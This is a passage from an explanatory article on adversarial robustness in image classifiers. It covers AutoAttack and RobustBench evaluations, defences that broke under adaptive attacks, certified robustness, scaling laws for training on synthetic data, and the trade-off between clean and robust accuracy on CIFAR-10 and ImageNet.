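| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

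Square is the weakest attack on the PGD-trained network but the strongest on k-winners-take-all, where FAB fooled the network on no additional images. Even on the PGD-trained network, combining the attacks works slightly better than using any one alone, because they succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, the measured accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher; that network's designers had restarted their own attack 180 times. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

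RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, which makes results from different research groups comparable. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured in any accepted test and is listed in a separate column. One entry, which adds a new component to an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its best known robust accuracy is only 64.20%, because adversarial examples made on the original network also worked against the modified one.

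### ClusTR and Jacobian regularisation

Researchers designed two of the defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list to produce side effects of adversarial training directly, hoping that this would also make the network robust.

As a side effect of adversarial training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, also called the Jacobian, looks a little like the original image when displayed as a picture, whereas in an ordinary network it looks like noise. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained a second network to tell these gradient pictures from real photographs, and trained the classifier to fool it. They reported 15.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Croce and Hein retrained the classifier with the published code, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.26%.

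Chan and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by attacking the classifier with adversarial examples made on other networks. These did less damage than a white-box attack, so the team concluded that masking was not the explanation. They may have been right, since automatic PGD on the ordinary loss reduced accuracy to 2.06%. The main problem was probably the short length of their attack. In their own results, accuracy was 50.0% after five steps of PGD, 27.6% after ten and 15.5% after 20, so it was still falling quickly when they stopped.

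In *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020) based their defence, ClusTR, on the observation that adversarially trained networks seem to represent images of the same class in similar ways. They trained a network to cluster its internal representations and classified each image by the nearest clusters. Their best version, which added a one-step form of TRADES, reached 91.03% clean accuracy and 74.04% under 100-step PGD. The second figure was almost 17 points above the next best method in their comparison and higher than the best known accuracy of any model on RobustBench.

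Alfarra and colleagues also designed an attack on the clustering loss, which lowered accuracy to 66.52%, and they declined to claim robustness against attacks other than PGD. RobustBench lists ClusTR at 0.00% robust accuracy, with the same clean accuracy of 91.03%, though it gives a larger network than the one in the paper. RobustBench does not explain the failure, but one possible cause is a flat loss. The clustering loss is exactly zero for any image well inside its own cluster, so an attack on that loss would have no gradient to follow there.

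### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack treats every defence alike, whereas an adaptive attack exploits the workings of one particular defence.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to make gradients useless. In the version with the best results, each layer of the network passes on only the largest tenth of its values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the output jump. With adversarial training, they reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, compared with 46.3% for the same design without this rule.

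AutoAttack brought this down to 18.50%, mainly through Square. Because Square searches at random, running it again can find adversarial examples that it missed the first time. RobustBench gives 7.40% as the best known estimate of the accuracy, after 30 restarts of Square and one of automatic PGD.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a smaller network that used the same defence. They plotted the loss around an image and saw a series of plateaus, with sudden jumps after changes of less than 0.1%. Because the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next, they averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points near the image. This largely cancelled out the jumps and left the overall slope. After 100 steps, the attack had reduced the network's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

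This is far worse than the 43.6% that Xiao and colleagues had measured for the same small network with adversarial training alone. The defence interfered with the gradient-based search for adversarial examples during training as well as testing, so the network trained on weak examples and never learned to resist strong ones.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

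One of the thirteen defences was a detector that added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the network's scores shifted too much, as they tend to for adversarial examples from standard attacks. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a change that would give the attacked image the same scores as an ordinary image from another class, even after added noise. Their attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

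### Why PGD training held up

The RobustBench results for PGD training and TRADES are much closer to the original claims:

| Method | Claimed | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClusTR | 74.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 36.64% |
| TRADES | 56.6% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
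| PGD training | 45.8% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

Athalye and colleagues believe that PGD training doesn't cause obfuscated gradients, and they note that Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all five warning signs. The network had been trained against a strong attack from the start, so a somewhat stronger one exposed only a few more weaknesses.

A defence can use adversarial training and still fail against stronger attacks. Feature scattering is a variant that chooses its training examples by how far they move the network's internal features. It seemed to beat TRADES by four points, but under AutoAttack it was more than seven points worse than the 2017 network.

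### Certified robustness

Since an untried attack may always do better, certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof that no permitted change alters the network's answer.

For a linear classifier, the proof is simple arithmetic. The three-value classifier in the previous section had weights of 1, −2 and 3 and gave its input a score of 0.6. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker can lower the score by at most 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.3. The score stays at 0.3 or more, so the answer remains "cat" under every permitted change.

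A program can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in a deep network's first layer could take, use those ranges to calculate the ranges in the second layer, and continue to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is safe. The ranges tend to be too wide because the calculation assumes that all values can be at their worst at once, even where no single image could cause that. The program may therefore fail to prove that a safe image is safe.

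RobustBench lists one network built for such proofs, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Its robust accuracy is provably at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 32.64%, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. For the PGD-trained network, AutoAttack gives an upper limit of 44.04%, but nobody has established a useful lower limit.

The certified network misclassifies more than half of ordinary images, so its guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. The loss is much smaller on handwritten digits. In Croce and Hein's tests, the network with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 93.96% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, also had a proven accuracy of 93.32%.

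A proof also depends on the correctness of the program that produces it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which reviews robustness testing and introduces a testing tool, cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### Changes outside the budget

Attacks and proofs test or establish robustness only to the changes that the threat model allows. A network certified against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value might fail at 9/255, or when someone rotates the picture. It might also fail under a different measure of size, such as one that allows large changes to a few pixels if the total stays small. Athalye and colleagues note that training only against changes capped at each pixel value gives limited protection under other measures.

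Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the testers counted only the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. Some models had improved on average across the attacks, but an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

### Automating the search for weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Researchers have since automated parts of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* replaces AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks with a program that chooses how to combine known attacks.

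Talluri's tool has more than 50 attacks and runs quick checks before the attacks that need a lot of computation. One check looks for gradient masking and was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, though this figure doesn't measure how many cases it missed. Another estimates robustness from how well a network's internal features separate the classes, without running an attack, and is about 30 times faster. It ranked roughly nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack.

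These tools choose among attacks that people have already designed. A 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, which Talluri summarises, tested whether language-model agents could break defences on their own. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises, similar to those in security competitions, but on only 13% of defences in real research code. A stronger language model succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Talluri attributes the lower success on real code to complications such as unfamiliar libraries and conflicting software versions.

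Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better. Even a 21% success rate on real defences is evidence that adaptive attacks don't always need a human designer.

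## The CIFAR-10 robustness record: more data, larger models, more computing

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2018, counting only networks that held up under strong attacks. RobustBench lists the main steps:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
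| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first improvement came from better training on the same 50,000 photographs. Most later progress came from more images, along with larger networks and the computing to train them.

### Why robustness takes more examples

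Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that a model can need far more training examples to become robust than to become accurate. A small example with a linear classifier shows why.

Suppose an image has 10,000 values. In class A, each value is +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, and in class B every sign is reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern. A learner uses the values of a single class A image as the weights of a classifier. On a new image of class A, the pattern adds about 1 per value to the score, or 10,000 in total. The noise mostly cancels out, typically moving the total by only about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

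An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. These weights are mostly noise, which does little harm on ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit all of it. The weights have an average size of about 4, so the attack lowers a score of 10,000 by about 20,000 and almost always succeeds. If the learner averages 100 images of class A instead, the noise shrinks to a tenth and the average size of the weights falls to about 1. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000 and nearly always fails.

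For data of this kind, Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but that the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, whatever the learning method. Photographs are much more complicated, so the theorem doesn't give the number of examples needed for CIFAR-10, but it is consistent with the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found.

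### Unlabelled and generated images

The 2019 entry with 59.53% adds unlabelled photographs to the training data. An ordinary classifier predicts their labels, and adversarial training then uses these predictions as if they were correct. Some are wrong, but ordinary classifiers make few mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so the extra photographs improve robustness despite the wrong labels.

Researchers then turned to generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* appeared in 2021, and its best network trained on 100 million of them. RobustBench has several entries with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which makes it easier to see what the data contributed:

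| Images used besides the 50,000 originals | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also differ in other ways, so the data may not account for the whole difference. Still, the model in the last row was trained on half as many synthetic images as the one above it, and its robust accuracy is more than four points higher. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) got this result in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by switching to a newer diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little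 at a time.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) tested the effect of image quality more directly. It sorted six million synthetic images into ten equal groups by how easily another network could tell them from real photographs, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group combined with the real photographs. Robust accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least realistic groups.

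The proportion of synthetic images matters too. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied it for a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Going from only real photographs to nine synthetic images for every real one raised the network's robust accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%, and its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%.

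The synthetic images help even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs. One likely reason is that the classifier no longer sees the same images hundreds of times and so has less chance to memorise them. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, suggest a less welcome reason. They found that the synthetic images resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

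Pan and colleagues attribute the resemblance to chance, since a generator that produces tens of millions of small images will produce some that are close to any given test image. This is different from leaking the test set, and nobody could pick out the useful 1% without the test images for comparison. But the resemblance means that the gains may be smaller on photographs that differ from CIFAR-10 in ways the generator has never learned.

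### A formula for robust loss

To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images at seven levels of quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after another network has processed them. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match exactly. A diffusion model that took five steps per image had an FID of 35.54, the same model with 20 steps had 1.82, and the best generator had 1.65.

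They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of the dataset. Theirs also includes image quality. With the fitted numbers filled in, it is:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.28}\,D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality, so enlarging the network or the dataset doesn't reduce it.

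The 2024 record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique. The images had an FID of 1.65. For these values, the three terms of the formula are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which give a predicted loss of 0.70. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to convert loss into accuracy. It predicts an accuracy of about 74%, and the measured accuracy was 73.71%. The formula also predicted results well at two levels of image quality that they had left out when fitting it.

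### Wasted computing in earlier records

Training one of these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for a language model. The number is much larger partly because training includes a search for adversarial examples, and partly because an image network applies each parameter at many positions in the picture. Training the record network takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

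A developer with a fixed amount of computing has to divide it between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. Given 100 times as much computing, the best choice is a network about nine times larger and a dataset about eleven times larger. When the images are poor, it is better to put more of the computing into the network, since additional images help less.

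The network that set the 2023 record did not follow this rule, because its 267 million parameters were too many for the number of training images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less than a third as much computing to run.

Gaining the remaining two points, to reach 73.71%, took about seven times as much computing. Both networks trained on one real photograph for every seven synthetic images. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%, so the real photographs are no longer essential once a generator has learned from them.

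### The predicted limit near 90%

If the network and the dataset were both infinitely large and the synthetic images were perfect, the loss would be 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, the loss would be 0.56 and robust accuracy about 84%. By the same formula, doubling the computing for the record network would add less than one percentage point, and reaching 80% with the same generator would take several thousand times as much computing.

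Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That much computing would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

This is a very long extrapolation. The estimate assumes about four billion times as much computing as the largest training runs used for the formula, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The limit also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues' second formula fits the poorest images better, and its remaining loss is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the limit nearer 87%.

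More importantly, all the networks behind the formula share one basic architecture and one training method, and a better method would follow a different curve. The formula is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 method is impractical, but it can't establish that 90% is the most any network could achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

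A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer applies. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled each altered image and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, was a fourth rater.

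The three people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label is based on this figure.

Using a stricter count, Bartoldson and colleagues got a lower number, 727 invalid images, or about 7% of the test set. They treated an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. One horse, for example, now looked like a dog. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

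Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points with or without these images, so they explain why nobody should expect 100% accuracy, but not why networks do worse than people.

The study shows that invalid images exist and are common enough to affect the results, but their exact proportion is much less certain. Three colleagues who knew the dataset and knew the images had been altered are not a representative sample. They also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of their mistakes came from the difficulty of reading a 32 × 32 pixel image. On the other hand, nobody checked the assumption that people would get all the other 7,371 images right.

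The comparison also favors people, because the attacks targeted the network. Attacks designed to fool people might lower their accuracy much further. The human figure of 90.46% may be close to the predicted limit for networks only by coincidence, because it depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study in which attacks on more robust networks fooled people more easily. If that holds here, attacks on a more robust network could produce more invalid images and lower the measured limit for people.

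Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, or designing attacks that must keep the original label valid. They also point out the security risk that someone could use a very robust network to make images that mislead people.

### Results since the 2024 record

The network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks it first. One entry, which adds MeanSparse to the same network, scores higher under standard AutoAttack, at 75.28%. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, but an attack adapted to it lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

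MeanSparse's improvements to two other networks also disappeared under better attacks. It raised an earlier CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but a better attack reduced this to 68.94%. For a network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% without MeanSparse.

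The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has a stronger claim to the record, though it isn't on the April list. It reaches 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, more than a percentage point above the leaderboard record, and 95.76% clean accuracy. It has 302 million parameters, fewer than the record network, and was trained on 50 million synthetic images of slightly lower quality, but for 10,000 epochs.

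Part of the improvement comes from the architecture. A smaller transformer with 85 million parameters reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, while the 2023 record network reached 70.69% with three times as many parameters and the same synthetic images. This supports the view that the formula describes only one family of networks, although the 0.62-point gain is small compared with the remaining gap to 90%.

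### ImageNet and web-scale data

ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's images. Researchers usually test with a budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Robust accuracy varies widely between networks. A ResNet-101 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) has 42.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget.

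In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, while the best earlier network in their comparison reached 59.6%. Their vision transformer has about a billion parameters and was trained on a collection of more than a billion web images. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% on ImageNet using synthetic images, a slightly better result if the perturbation budget is the same.

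Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so they need a different training objective. Wang, Li and colleagues used an already trained language network to turn each caption into a list of numbers, and trained the image network to produce a similar list for the matching picture. The attack alters the picture to make its list less similar to the caption's. To classify a photograph, the program compares the photograph's list with the lists for the names of the 1,000 classes.

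They also had to reduce the computing that the search needed. For most of the training, the network saw images reduced to 84 × 84 pixels and the attack took only two steps. A much shorter second stage used larger images and three steps. In a smaller experiment, adding such a second stage raised robust accuracy by 13 points. The whole run took about 12 times as much computing as the previous best network, and they estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without these reductions.

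Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger networks helped little without enough data. On the standard ImageNet training set, moving from their middle-sized transformer to a much larger one raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points. On a dataset about ten times the size, the same change added 2.2 points. They saw no sign of a plateau even in their longest runs. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found steady but diminishing returns across 36 vision models, as robustness rose with the logarithm of both data and model size. Its tests used changes such as random noise, masks and shifts in style, not gradient attacks.

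Training at this scale also gave more protection against changes outside the threat model. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network only against changes that were capped for each pixel value, then tested it against changes that were capped in overall size. When size was measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows larger changes to some pixels, accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network. When size was measured as the plain sum of the changes, accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

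## What robust models lose on ordinary images

The CIFAR-10 record network of Bartoldson and colleagues classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, while the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%. Papers on robust training seldom report the accuracy of ordinary networks, so readers can't tell how much clean accuracy was lost in training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The robust models were less accurate on average, whichever ordinary models Bunzel chose.

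### The gap across 186 models

The size of the loss depends a great deal on that choice. Bunzel compares each robust model with the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard for the same dataset, and with the median model there. Both comparisons mix two things, because robust models often use older designs that would trail the leaders even without adversarial training. Bunzel therefore also looks up the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, which comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. The average losses of clean accuracy, in percentage points, are:

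| Test | Models | Against the best | Against the median | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall size of the change | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |

Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary model of its time gave almost the same result as comparing it with the best model overall. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.37% in 2019.

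Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the models, but 94 of these matches use a related architecture because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. On ImageNet every match is exact, and on CIFAR-10 the related architectures make little difference. On CIFAR-100 they matter, and the figure of 17.47 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 network, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its reference, so the reference must be 95.34%. That is exactly the figure Bunzel uses for the same related architecture on CIFAR-10. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and against that reference the loss would be under six points. The exact matches give a safer estimate of about 14 points, though only ten networks have one. (Some figure captions in VanillaBench also contradict its tables. One puts the clean accuracy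 of every robust CIFAR-10 network at 64% or less, while the tables give an average of 87.49%.)

The averages also include failed defences such as ClusTR and Jacobian regularisation, whose high clean accuracy makes the loss that comes with robustness look smaller than it is. The ten most robust networks for each dataset fall short of the best ordinary model's clean accuracy by an average of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. All of these figures are also averages over classes, and some classes lose far more accuracy than others.

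An experiment that changes only the training avoids the problem of finding a match. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network with several budgets and tested each version at the budget used to train it:

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
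| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

With an attack budget of 8/255, training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. On handwritten digits, training with a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.36% versus 99.31% with ordinary training.

### Why the loss can be unavoidable

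Tsipras and colleagues argue that lower accuracy on ordinary images is not necessarily caused by a flaw in the training method. They describe an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η = 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and each weak feature matches the label's sign only about 51% of the time.

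Their average is much more informative. It still has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, because most of the noise cancels out. The average is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta}{1/\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi(3) \approx 0.9987$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The answer is the same for any d. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely on the average, because the average is right more often than the strong feature.

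Suppose an attacker can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06. Shifting all the weak features against the label moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and their average is right only 0.13% of the time (Φ(−3)). The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so a robust classifier has to give up almost five points of clean accuracy.

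A compromise between the two does badly. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and a classifier can get these right only by relying on the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. But the attacker can create the same disagreement in any of the other 95% of cases, and the classifier will then rely on the weak features and be wrong. Those cases are 19 times as common, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% can lower robust accuracy by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is part of the task.

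They found something similar in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a threshold of usefulness. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most useful pixels. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training, and adding weaker pixels made them more accurate but less robust.

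### The distance between classes

Photographs may differ from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes come to one another. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, the same measure that limits the attacker. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212 of the brightness range apart, almost seven times the attacker's usual budget of 0.031, or 8/255. They found similar results on three other datasets after they removed a few duplicated or very noisy images.

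When classes are more than twice the attack budget apart, a perfect classifier exists, which gives each image the label of the nearest class. An attacked CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its own class and, by these measurements, at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the attack can't change the label this classifier gives it. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues describe, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the attacker can move each weak feature from the mean of one class to the mean of the other.

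The proof depends on where each class lies among all possible images, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples. Their distance measure also counts images as far apart too easily. Two unrelated photographs can differ in any of 3,072 pixel values, and one large difference is enough, even if both show cats. The labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues showed that an attack within the budget can turn an image into a recognisable picture of another class, so the classes may be closer together than the samples suggest.

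Their experiments are stronger evidence that training methods are at fault. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, a gap of 16.33 points, compared with 6.19 for an ordinary network. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of training images and 43.51% of test images correctly. It was therefore both accurate and robust on its training images, but much less so on new ones.

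Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% but clean accuracy only from 84.46% to 84.69%. Clean accuracy rose more on photographs of house numbers, where adding dropout to plain adversarial training raised it from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy on those photographs, at 96.66%. The robust accuracies were measured with ten-step PGD, so stronger attacks would lower them.

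### Too few training images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain the same failure as a shortage of data. They point out that people recognise images accurately and ignore small perturbations, so a classifier with both properties exists. (Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this. People do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore.)

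Training on altered images can make a model worse on ordinary ones, even when the altered images have correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues show how this happens in a model with three weights. Suppose the correct rule multiplies three inputs by 4, 0 and 1 and adds the products. A learner sees one example, with inputs (0, 0, 1) and output 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, which are 0, 0 and 1. The first weight is wrong by 4 and the others are right.

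The learner then gets a second example, with inputs (1, 1, 0) and the correct output, 4. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 2, 2 and 1. The first weight's error falls to 2, but the second weight, which had been right, is now also wrong by 2. This makes predictions worse overall if the second input is usually much larger than the first. For example, if the inputs vary independently around zero and have average squared values of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 16 to 4 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 44. The new example was correct, but the learner had too little data to divide the output correctly between the first two weights. One more suitable example would let it find the correct weights.

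To remedy the loss of clean accuracy, Raghunathan and colleagues use adversarial training on extra photographs labelled by an ordinary model, the method behind the 2019 RobustBench entry. Training on these labels keeps the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on ordinary images. They prove that the method removes the loss entirely for linear models with noise-free data and unlimited unlabelled examples.

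### Which explanation fits

If the conflict lay entirely in the images, extra data would leave the loss unchanged. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the same 500,000 unlabelled images to both kinds of training:

| Training | Clean accuracy without extra images | Clean accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 87.3% | 91.8% |
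| Loss | 7.9 points | 4.6 points |

The extra images removed about two-fifths of the accuracy loss on ordinary images and also raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. These two gains together are hard to explain if the loss is inherent.

Later results support the same conclusion. The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10, has 94.78% clean accuracy. A robust network of the same design, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. Another, trained with a different method and 10 million synthetic images, has 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy. The losses in clean accuracy are therefore 2.34 and 1.09 points, but this comparison favours adversarial training, because the ordinary network had no synthetic images and more data would probably have helped it too. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the clean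 accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of this design, which adds about 1.2 points to each loss.

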